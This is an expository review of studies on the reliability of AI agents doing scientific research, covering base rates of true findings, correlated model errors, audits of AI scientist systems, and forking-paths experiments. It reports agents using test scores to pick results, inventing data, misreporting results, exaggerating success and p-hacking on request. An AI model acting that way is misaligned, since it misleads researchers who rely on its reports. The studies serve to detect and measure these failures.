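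Newer models show a similar pattern. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, gives agents 29 open-ended research tasks and 24 hours for each. Agents can submit as often as they like but see only validation scores. The average hidden-test score kept improving throughout the 24 hours, and models that submitted more often did not do clearly better. In one example run, by Claude Fable 5.1, the hidden-test score fell while the validation score was still rising. Bespoke Labs cautions that a gap between the two scores doesn't prove overfitting.

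### How many positive results are true

Most scientific claims are not leaderboard scores. They are statements such as "this gene affects this disease", which a researcher tests and reports if the result looks unlikely to be chance. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, modelled such claims in the way doctors interpret a diagnostic test. The quantity he wanted is the positive predictive value, the share of claims reported as positive that are true. It depends on three numbers: the share $\pi$ of tested hypotheses that are true, the power (the probability that a study detects a true effect) and the false-positive rate $\alpha$:

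$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi \times \text{power}}{\pi \times \text{power} + (1-\pi)\,\alpha}.$$

Suppose AI agents test 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true, with a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%. They detect 80 of the 100 true effects and get positive results for 495 of the 9,900 false hypotheses. Of the 575 positive results, 14% are true. If 10% of the hypotheses had been true, 64% of the positive results would be true.

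Suppose someone repeats all 575 studies on new data without knowing what the agents found. About 64 of the 80 true effects pass again, but only about 25 of the 495 false ones do, so 72% of the surviving claims are true. This requires 575 more studies and misses about 16 real effects.

| Situation | 10% of hypotheses true | 1% true |
|---|---|---|
| One clean study of each | 64% | 14% |
| Positive results repeated blind on new data | 97% | 72% |
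| Ten teams study each; any positive counts | 22% | 2% |
| A leak raises the false-positive rate to 30% | 23% | 3% |

The row with ten teams assumes that each collects its own data. The chance that at least one gets a false positive is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. Ioannidis used this to argue that a finding is less likely to be true when more teams study the same question, and the same applies to one laboratory that runs ten agents and publishes whichever result is positive.

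Many claims have failed to replicate in fields that resemble these examples. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links that researchers had studied at least three times, only six had replicated consistently.

Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed with Ioannidis that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but called his argument partly circular. They objected that the bias term in his full model weakens the evidence from every study so much that few could ever be convincing. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with or without bias, and that bias limits the share of positive claims that can be true, however good the statistics are. If bias turns 10% of would-be negative results into positive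 ones, and 10% of hypotheses are true, at most 53% of positive claims can be true, even when every study is otherwise perfect. According to *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, other critics think his assumptions were too pessimistic.

The dispute about AI-produced claims is mainly about $\pi$, the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Agents make unpromising ideas easy to test, which would lower $\pi$, but they may also become good at choosing promising ones. A laboratory that does not know $\pi$ can still protect itself with a stricter threshold. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.1% raises the 14% in the example to 89%, and a typical study needs only about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same power. A stricter threshold does little against a leak, because a false effect caused by a leak also becomes more convincing as the data grow.

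### Agents that make the same mistakes

The 72% figure assumes the repeat is independent, so that a false result has only a 5% chance of passing again. That chance is higher if a second agent uses the same leaked file or shares the first agent's misconceptions. If the second agent repeated half of the first one's false positives, the share of surviving claims that are true would rise from 14% to only 21%.

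Adding more agents doesn't solve the problem if their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of $\rho$, averaging the estimates of $K$ agents reduces variance only as much as averaging $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$ independent estimates. At a correlation of 0.5, averaging the estimates of a hundred agents is equivalent to averaging about two independent ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistake. One leaderboard had answers from 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often. So did more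 accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared companies and designs, so adding a second agent from another company may help less as models improve.

Some of this agreement may come from wrong answer keys or from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which people might choose too. Whatever its cause, the agreement limits what a majority vote can achieve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

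*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong answers, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of the models. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. The unanimous agreement would have looked like strong confirmation to anyone without the answer key.

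Kim and colleagues also used the best model from each company to mark the other models' answers. The markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a marker accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. Some especially overrated models from their own company. The markers also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a marker rejected the right answer wherever its own was wrong.

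## Experiments that looked for errors in research done by AI agents

Language models often agree on wrong answers, so when one model confirms another's finding, that is weak evidence that the finding is right. To measure how often AI agents make mistakes, researchers have therefore compared the agents' work with independent references, such as an expert's own analysis or a task's best honest score, which the researchers already knew. These studies are small, and each can detect only some kinds of error.

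### Crashes, visible errors and silent errors

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the research, and Anthropic's Claude Code ran the experiments and drafted the text. Three of the four attempts failed, and some of the agents' mistakes were easier to notice than others.

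Some mistakes crashed the program. In one project, the agent got the mathematics of a planning step wrong, and the program stopped when it tried to multiply two tables of numbers with incompatible shapes. A crash does not produce a false finding, but an attempt to fix a problem can. When training in the same project ran too slowly, the agent treated the delay as a fault and replaced the tree search, which was the point of the project, with a simpler standard method. The agent kept the original name, and a second agent that evaluated the output pointed out that the name no longer fitted.

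A careful reader would notice two other mistakes in the results. The project compared the new method with a standard one on a simple game, but both avoided disaster almost every time, so the comparison could not show which was better. The agent also ran the test with only one random starting point.

In another project, the agent rewrote an existing program that learns by trial and error and accidentally fed it zeros instead of the real rewards. The program kept running, but the part that should have learned from rewards learned nothing. One warning sign was that the rewritten program performed 95% below published benchmarks. If the agent had compared its new method only with this broken version, a paper could have reported an improvement that did not exist.

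Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe a run in which Kosmos, an AI scientist system from Edison Scientific, analysed the brain chemistry of mice. Its report stated that in one group, which had five mice, levels of a molecule called carnosine fell as the proportion of certain fats rose, and that this relationship was very strong and statistically significant. A scientist who repeated the analysis found only a slight relationship, with a p-value of about 0.3, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 30% of the time. The scientist concluded that Kosmos had somehow mixed up the values for some of the mice.

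Swapping two values can be enough to make a result significant. In this invented example, five mice are ranked 1 to 5 by carnosine, and their fat ranks, in the same order, are 3, 4, 5, 1 and 2. The correlation is −0.5, with a p-value of about 0.39. If the code mistakenly swaps the fat values of the first and third mice, the list becomes 5, 4, 3, 1 and 2. The correlation becomes −0.9 and the p-value about 0.04, which most journals would accept as significant. The program doesn't crash, every number is still a real measurement, and the group average hasn't changed, so routine checks for missing or impossible values would find nothing. Kosmos links each statement to its code, so an auditor could trace the error, but someone reading only the report could not.

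### Redoing the work of one AI scientist system

The statement about the mice was one of 102 that Mitchener and colleagues took from three Kosmos reports and gave to expert scientists to check. The scientists had the data but not Kosmos's code. They confirmed 79.4% of the statements, including 47 of 55 based on data analysis (85.5%), 23 of 28 about the literature (82.1%), and 11 of 19 that interpreted or combined results (57.9%). Because the last group had only 19 statements, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 36% and 77%.

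The 57.9% figure probably overstates how often Kosmos's interpretations are right, because the evaluators were told to assume that the findings behind an interpretation were correct and to judge only whether the conclusion followed. An interpretation of the mixed-up mouse data could therefore have passed.

Faulty interpretations are at least easier to see. Kosmos interpreted a small difference in fats between two groups of mice (31.0% and 30.0%) as a sign of adaptation to cold, although the untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%. The evaluators rejected that interpretation. In a report on diabetes, Kosmos searched several databases for links between five genes and twelve regulatory proteins and based part of its explanation on a single match with a p-value of 0.042. Unless Kosmos had corrected that figure for the number of tests, the match is weak evidence, because twelve independent tests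 would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance about 46% of the time. Other data that the team examined do support a role for one of the genes.

A typical discovery in a Kosmos report consists of 25 claims. At the audit's average error rate, about five of them would be wrong, and the report would not show which. If a conclusion depended on eight data-analysis statements, each with an 85.5% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, all eight would be right 29% of the time.

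That calculation is too pessimistic about conclusions that don't depend on every claim, and some of Kosmos's main findings did hold up on separate data. One was that a family of genes becomes less active with age in a vulnerable part of the mouse brain. Mitchener and colleagues found the same decline, though smaller, in another research group's data. But they highlighted seven discoveries, and the audit covered three reports that the team considered representative, so neither result shows how often a new user's main finding would be true. They also say that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and significant.

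### Traps with known answers

An expert audit can find an error without showing why the system made it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah instead built tasks for which they knew what honest research could achieve. They tested two open-source AI scientist systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, on these tasks, changing one condition at a time.

The researchers invented a task so that no model could have seen it in training. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether its label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares. The systems had to develop a method for predicting the label from examples.

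To find out whether the systems trained on test data, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would disagree with every reversed label, so it could not score much above 80% or 70%. With 10,000 test items, luck would add less than a percentage point, so a method would need to have seen the reversed labels to score much higher.

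Four of the 40 runs scored between 97% and 100%, all of them by The AI Scientist-v2. None had trained on the test data. The high scores came from the habit mentioned earlier, of using only part of the supplied data or inventing new data, which the two systems did in seven of the 40 runs. In one of those runs, Agent Laboratory scored 66% on invented data, below the 70% limit, so the score gave no hint of what had happened. The log explained that the invented data would allow faster training or prototyping. (Luo and colleagues also found that an automated auditor did much better with logs and code than with the paper alone.)

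Accounts of this experiment conflict on whether the two systems looked at test data during training. The summary and transcript of *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk by Kasirzadeh (2025), one of the experiment's three researchers, both say they did. The paper reports that neither did, and it is more reliable because it gives the results of each run.

The finding that neither system leaked data covers only some kinds of leak. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see whether agents take them, distinguishes three routes by which test information can reach a model: related records, near-copies and repeated scoring. Luo and colleagues supplied data that they had already split, so the systems could not repeat the overlap in The AI Scientist's workshop paper. Checking scores against a limit can also miss small leaks in weak methods. Nine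 of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 60%, and a leak that added ten points to any of them would have gone unnoticed.

Repeated use of test scores was where both systems failed. Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects and chose five attempts from each, so that the attempt with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score, and so on down to the worst. They had each system pick the best of the five. Then they reversed the order of the test scores, giving the worst one to the attempt with the best training and validation scores, and had the system choose again. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices. Each system made 200 choices under each condition:

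| Attempt chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist-v2, original scores | The AI Scientist-v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The developers could prevent this by hiding the test scores from the part of the system that chooses. The experiment doesn't show how much choosing by test score inflates published results. If five attempts were equally good, each with a true accuracy of 80%, picking the one with the best test score would raise the reported accuracy by about half a percentage point with 10,000 test items and about 2.3 points with 400.

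Luo and colleagues also asked the systems to test their methods on four of 20 versions of the task. They labeled each version with a random code that hid its difficulty and shuffled the list for every run. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it chose the first four on the list. Random selection would choose the first four about once in 4,845 runs.

The AI Scientist-v2 chose easier versions more often when it was given the previous best scores, which were higher for those versions. Without the scores, 18.0% of its choices came from the easiest of five groups, close to the 20% expected by chance, compared with 47.1% when it had them. Choosing easy versions makes the final accuracy look impressive, but it doesn't necessarily make it easier to claim an advance, because a high previous score is harder to beat. The system may simply have treated a high score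 as a sign of a good benchmark.

Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist-v2 clearly chose its measures of accuracy to make its results look better. Luo and colleagues invented two equally sensible measures and altered the test labels to lower the score on one or the other. Agent Laboratory reported only the first measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, including the ten in which it was the less favourable. The AI Scientist-v2 used other measures instead of these two in 16 of its 40 runs.

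### What newer agents do

Both of those systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tested later agents on improving small language models through further training. All of the agents showed that they knew not to train on test data, but OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max did so on one benchmark, BFCL, with three of the four models it was improving. The public copy of that benchmark has a section labelled "train" that actually contains the test questions. The agent often failed to notice this, and a person who trusted the label would have made the same mistake. As with the civil-war dataset that several teams reused, the fault was in the data file.

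Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of a 2026 agent, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The first question was how to control a language model's personality traits, and the second was how to detect that a model for tables of data had become less accurate because the incoming data had changed. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. These reviewers scored the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

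Crashes were no longer much of an obstacle. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves, including a missing directory that kept four rented machines restarting. The problems the reviewers objected to were visible in the papers. In the second study, the agent tried six approaches, mostly on data it had altered, and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours. It then argued that no detector of the required kind could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". If one of the approaches did work, but a small experiment had only a 30% chance of showing it, the agent would have missed it 70% of the time.

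Unlike leakage, which makes a weak method look good, this mistake makes an untested idea look refuted, so other researchers might abandon the idea. The agent's own automated reviewer had raised the same objection. In both studies, the agents mostly responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better result. Seven of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misreported a result. The main agent, which had instructions to check its helpers' work, caught all five before the final draft. Without those instructions, some might have gone unnoticed. The analysis still had problems. David Africa, who reviewed the study of personality traits, wrote that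 its results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices", meaning choices made after seeing the data.

The agents that Trehan and Chopra used tended to exaggerate. They declared success after obvious failures, partly because they relied on their own summaries instead of the raw logs. They also called their work "seminal" in drafts. Their one successful paper reported that a proposed way of detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules did not work. The researchers had to point out meaningless outputs and statistically insignificant results, then tone down the draft. The paper passed a code audit and was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required the first author to be an AI system.

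The newer agents may be more honest, but the evidence is limited. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also produced a poor paper but recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. That makes three main runs with no sign of deception. If newer agents still changed their data as often as Luo and colleagues observed, in seven of 40 runs, there would be a 56% chance of seeing no such changes in three runs. The log review could also have missed silent errors.

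The rejections are limited evidence, because the reviewers knew that AI agents had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and are coauthors of the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit, and they say this may have affected the study's design and how they read the results. The team has published the reviews and the logs of one study so that others can check. It could not test Anthropic's stronger model Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

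## Experiments that gave many AI agents the same data and question

Two careful analysts can avoid all the errors described so far and still get different answers from the same data. They have to decide which measure to use, whom to leave out and what to adjust for, and several options are often defensible. Statisticians call these choices forking paths. In one experiment, 73 teams of social scientists used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Borjas and Breznau (2026) later found that teams opposed to immigration tended to report that it reduces support for welfare, and teams in favour of it tended to report the opposite.

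Nobody could see how those teams had reached their answers. Agents leave logs, and running a hundred agents costs less than hiring one research assistant, so several groups have now repeated this kind of experiment with agents.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, chose four questions on which published studies disagree: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two short paragraphs stating opposing beliefs, and assigned each belief to 20 agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the agents working on a question had the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously.

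Each agent worked in ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten statistical models, known as specifications, and used the results to plan the next ten. It then picked one of the 100 to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

On the immigration question, the agents disagreed much as the human teams had. Miao and colleagues measured the change in support for welfare when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of this effect from the pro- and anti-immigration human teams differed by 2.8 percentage points. The two groups of agents differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. The agents' estimates also leaned towards their assigned beliefs on the other three questions.

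Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which destroyed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The gap shrank to 0.8 points but was still far too large to be due to chance. Because the data no longer contained a real effect, the remaining gap had to come from the agents' choices.

An AI reviewer built on a different company's model found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Miao and colleagues also gave 40 of the reports to people with PhD-level training in statistics, with three reviewing each report, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them. Like readers of a published paper, the reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen specification, so they could not know about the other 99 specifications.

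Before the AI review, another agent had checked each analysis and corrected its statistical methods where necessary, so the 86% pass rate describes corrected work. The human reviewers often disagreed about which reports were acceptable. The AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, while passing every report would have matched it on 31. The pass rates show that reviewers accepted most of the analyses, but they are weaker evidence that the analyses deserved to pass.

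### How the gap opened

In the first round, agents assigned opposite beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. Their results diverged over the following rounds, as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try. The gap widened again at the end, because agents usually reported a specification whose result was closer to their assigned belief than their final-round average. Miao and colleagues call these two stages exploration and selection, and both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

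In the logs, two agents fitted almost the same simple regression, and both found that more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded this as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to adjust for fixed differences between countries. This objection is standard, and the adjustment did not favor the agent's preferred answer, since it made a positive result somewhat less likely across all the agents' analyses. But the objection gave the agent a reason to keep exploring after a result that the anti-immigration agent had accepted.

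The choice of how to measure immigration mattered most. An analyst can use the stock (the share of residents born abroad) or the flow (arrivals minus departures in a given period). Specifications that used stocks mostly gave negative results, while those that used flows mostly gave positive ones. The odds of using flows were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. Both measures are legitimate, so a reviewer of a single report would have no reason to object to either.

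### Newer models and stated beliefs

Assigned beliefs may have less effect on newer models. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the immigration experiment with the same prompts on a corrected copy of the data. With Sonnet 4.6, their results were similar to those of Miao and colleagues. Of the anti-immigration agents, 13 of 18 reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief.

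*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* tested the same immigration question with two models of intermediate age, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The researchers ran each agent 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a prompt describing a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The belief changed which methods the agents used, but here too the average estimate hardly moved.

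Prompt design may explain part of the difference between the two original studies. Miao and colleagues did not tell any agent to look for a particular result, but they told the agents to trust their own judgment about which findings were credible, and began every round with a reminder to recall their perspective. An agent that gets this reminder ten times while it searches may drift further than one that is given a belief once. But Gunsilius and colleagues kept those prompts and changed the model, so the prompts alone can't explain why the effect disappeared in their experiment.

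*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* included a third prompt, which asked the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. With this prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20 with the neutral prompt. Its estimates changed much less. The share that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be chance with so few runs. Codex, the agent built on GPT-5.5, increased its supportive conclusions only from 3 to 5.

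Claude Code mostly reached its new conclusions by leaving out the rule that would have prevented them. In 11 of the neutral runs, its plan stated in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six measures of welfare support had to show a significant negative effect. When the prompt asked for a supportive result, only 8 plans included such a rule, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without one concluded that the hypothesis was supported. Someone who checked only the estimates would have missed the problem, because it was in the sentence that summarised them.

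### Agents asked for a compelling result

Many researchers might ask an agent for its most interesting finding, though few would tell it to confirm a hypothesis. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment programme that had no effect on anything, then asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study. A test chosen in advance would give a significant result in about 5% of such trials. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%.

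The results were similar with real data. The researchers took data from three published economics studies and removed any treatment effect, either by shuffling the treatment labels or by inventing a treatment that nobody had received. GPT-6-Luna still reported a significant effect in 94% to 100% of the datasets, depending on the study.

A report of a significant result is less harmful if it includes a warning to the reader. The prompt asked agents to discuss how exploratory the finding was, and some added warnings. But depending on the model, 31% to 85% of the reports with significant findings opened without any concrete reason for doubt.

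Something similar has happened in daily work at Meta. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that helps staff interpret A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. The language model decides which procedures to run, and conventional software computes every number. This protects the arithmetic, but in some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. It suggested, for example, removing the readings from unfavourable days. Daley and colleagues do not say how often this happened.

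Some of the pressure came from the staff, who wanted positive results and could get another breakdown of the data in seconds. Analysts' time had previously limited such searches. Agents refuse some requests of this kind, but Daley and colleagues cite *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (Asher and colleagues, 2026), in which rewording the request weakened the refusals. According to Miao and colleagues, that study and a similar one found only modest shifts when the prompt hinted at a preferred direction. Meta now audits completed sessions for signs of such searches and expects teams to base launch decisions on measures they fixed before the test began.

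### The m-value

A p-value cannot reveal this kind of search, because it takes the analysis as given. Miao and colleagues propose a companion, the m-value, which takes the data as given and varies the analysis. It is the probability that another defensible analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme. If $T(A)$ is the result of analysis $A$ and $t_0$ is the reported result, then

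$$m = 2\min\{\Pr[T(A) \le t_0],\ \Pr[T(A) \ge t_0]\}.$$

The probabilities are for an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones. Doubling the smaller probability allows for extreme results in either direction, as in an ordinary two-sided test.

Suppose a paper reports that coffee drinkers are healthier, with an estimate 2.6 times its standard error (a z-statistic of 2.6), which gives a p-value of about 0.009. Suppose also that agents carry out 1,000 defensible analyses of the same survey and only 12 reach a z-statistic of 2.6 or more. The m-value is then 2 × 12/1,000, or 0.024. If 300 had reached 2.6, the m-value would be 0.6 and the p-value would still be 0.009. In the first case, few other analysts would have reported a result as strong as the paper's. Its authors may have found it by luck, by searching, or because they knew something the others didn't. In the second case, many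 analysts would have reported a result at least as strong.

To estimate m-values for the immigration question, Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents with each of the two opposing beliefs and 20 with none. The agents logged about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed automated checks and the AI review. Collecting them cost about $100, and they can be reused for any claim based on the same data and question. The middle 95% of the z-statistics ranged from −5.3, a strong negative effect, to 2.9, a significant positive one.

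They then calculated m-values for 897 specifications that the human teams had reported. If those had been typical of the collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant human results. Miao and colleagues read this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. Some of the excess may instead arise because about a fifth of the human specifications used types of model that the agents never tried, which could produce unusual results even without selective reporting.

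A claim with a small m-value can still be right, because an expert might use the one measure that suits the question when most analysts would pick a poorer one. A large m-value doesn't show that a claim is right either. If the survey happened to include unusually healthy coffee drinkers, or if the file contained a leak like the one in the civil-war data, every analysis would have the same fault and they might all agree.

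Gunsilius and colleagues also object that the m-value depends on which analysts one imagines, and Miao and colleagues partly concede this. Adding agents with extreme anti-immigration beliefs would make a strongly negative result look more ordinary, even though neither the data nor the reported analysis had changed. The measure held up when Miao and colleagues rebuilt the collection with GPT-5.4, as 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. But the method uses assigned beliefs to produce a wide range of analyses, and newer models seem to ignore those beliefs.

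### Replaying the agent to correct a p-value

Gunsilius and colleagues vary the data while keeping the agent and its prompt the same, to see whether the agent would still have reported an analysis if its result had looked less impressive.

They illustrate the problem with an agent that chooses between two analyses. When the first has a p-value of $p$, the agent reports it with probability $1-p$, so it is more likely to report the first analysis when the evidence looks strong. If there is no real effect, $p$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the agent reports the first analysis half the time. The chance that $p$ is below 0.05 and the agent reports the first analysis is 0.04875. The false positive rate among reported results from the first analysis is therefore 0.04875/0.5, or 9.75%, nearly twice the nominal 5%.

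A real agent's habits are unknown, but researchers can measure them by running it again. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the original data.
2. Run the agent's finished code on each subsample, and sort the subsamples by whether the p-value is at most the original one, $u$, or above it.
3. Start the agent afresh on subsamples from both groups, with the original prompt, and record how often it chooses the same analysis. Call these shares $a_1$ for the favourable group and $a_0$ for the other.
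4. Replace the reported p-value $u$ with

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}.$$

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, $a_1 = a_0$ and the p-value does not change.

In one test, an imaginary researcher at a pro-immigration think tank asked GPT-6-Luna to lead with the most compelling finding. The agent ran the same regression on six measures of support for welfare and got a negative estimate each time. It reported the result for support for unemployed people because it was the clearest, with a p-value of 0.0123. The researchers then replayed the agent on random sets of 16 of the 46 countries. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 others (6.4%), which gives a corrected p-value of about 0.03, so the finding survived with less certainty. Its m-value was about 0.23, so it did not look unusual beside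 other agents' analyses, and the selection was apparent only from the replays.

In the simulated employment trials, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's false positives from 98% to 5.1%, but the corrected test missed some real effects. When the researchers added an effect that a test chosen in advance would detect 79% of the time, the corrected test detected it 50% of the time. For a larger effect, the detection rates were 99% for the test chosen in advance and 88% for the corrected test. In 19 of the 99 usable trials, none of the 640 replays produced the original analysis, so the researchers could not estimate a correction and counted the result as not significant.

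Researchers can also compare agents by the ratio of the corrected p-value to the original, which Gunsilius and colleagues call the selection multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means the agent's choice did not depend on how good the result looked. Gunsilius and colleagues gave several models the data from a famous 1994 study of minimum wages in fast-food restaurants and asked for the most statistically compelling result.

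| Model | Significant results in simulated trials with no effect | Selection multiplier, minimum-wage data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 1.72 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 1.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | about 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | not tested |

Sonnet refused to pick the most compelling result. Its stated reason was that choosing the smallest of about 30 p-values would overstate the evidence. The 1994 study appeared in its logs in 18.7% of the replays, so the model may have been repeating a known analysis, but the multiplier stayed close to 1 when the researchers disguised the data. Sonnet also reported significant effects in three-quarters of the trials that had no real effect, so an agent's refusal in one setting is a poor guide to what it will do in another.

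Agents also tried to correct their own results, with little success. GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests in its minimum-wage analysis and applied a standard correction for multiple tests, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, its count varied from 6 to 194, so the size of the correction depended on how much the agent happened to search. Replaying the agent gave a p-value of 0.053. In the simulated trials, where every significant finding was false, no model reported its corrected p-value as the headline figure the prompt asked for.

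The replay method required 3,000 replays for the minimum-wage analysis. Its correction assumes that the agent's code is right, that the agent describes its analysis accurately, and that it behaves similarly on small subsamples and on the full data. The correction would not remove a leak, because every subsample would share it. It also assumes that the person wrote the prompt without reacting to the results, so the method cannot replay the process at Meta, where staff could look at an answer and ask again.

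### What disagreement among agents is worth

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, tested whether disagreement among AI agents goes away. They repeated a study in which 164 teams of finance researchers had tested six hypotheses about a stock market, which took about 27 years of human work. Gao and Xiao gave ten years of trading data for one large fund to 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

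The agents' estimates of the annual growth in trading volume varied widely, with the middle half spread over 10.7 percentage points. Some agents had counted the shares traded and others their value in dollars, which also rises when the share price does. This choice explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that used the same measure, the middle half of the estimates spanned no more than a quarter of a percentage point. The disagreement was useful because it showed that "volume" had two meanings and that the hypothesis needed rewording, which a single agent's report would not have revealed.

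The pattern was less clear for other hypotheses. For market efficiency, the choice of measure explained only about 17% of the variation, and one detail of the calculation changed the sign of the typical estimate.

Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers criticise each report and let the agents revise their work, but this hardly reduced the spread of their estimates. When the agents were shown the five top-rated reports, most of the disagreement vanished, largely because they copied those reports. Anyone who saw only the final estimates might have mistaken this agreement for stronger evidence, although there was no new evidence. In trial runs without proper isolation, agents had also found and copied one another's files.

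Agents can also get similar results because they tend to make the same choices. Sonnet and Opus each tended to use particular measures, and much of the variation was between the two models, so a laboratory that ran only one of them would see less disagreement and might be more confident than it should be. The agents also used a narrower range of methods than the human teams had. A majority vote among similar models is unreliable for the same reason.

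The spread is therefore informative when someone can trace it to specific choices and judge each choice separately. It is a fault when an agent's choice follows what the user hopes to hear and the report shows only the result. In either case, the share of analyses that reach a conclusion is not the probability that the conclusion is true. In the collection that Miao and colleagues built, 71% of the specifications gave a negative estimate of immigration's effect on support for welfare, but that percentage partly reflects how often the agents chose to measure immigration as a stock.

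Gao and Xiao listed the analysis choices directly instead of sampling agents. One agent lists the defensible options for analyzing a published study, a second discards those it considers invalid before anyone has seen an estimate, a third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the work. They applied this to ten papers from a leading management journal, for tens of dollars each, and reproduced the original estimates in all ten. The effects usually kept their published direction but often lost statistical significance. For each paper's main result, the share of valid specifications that preserved both direction and significance ranged from 0% to 78%.

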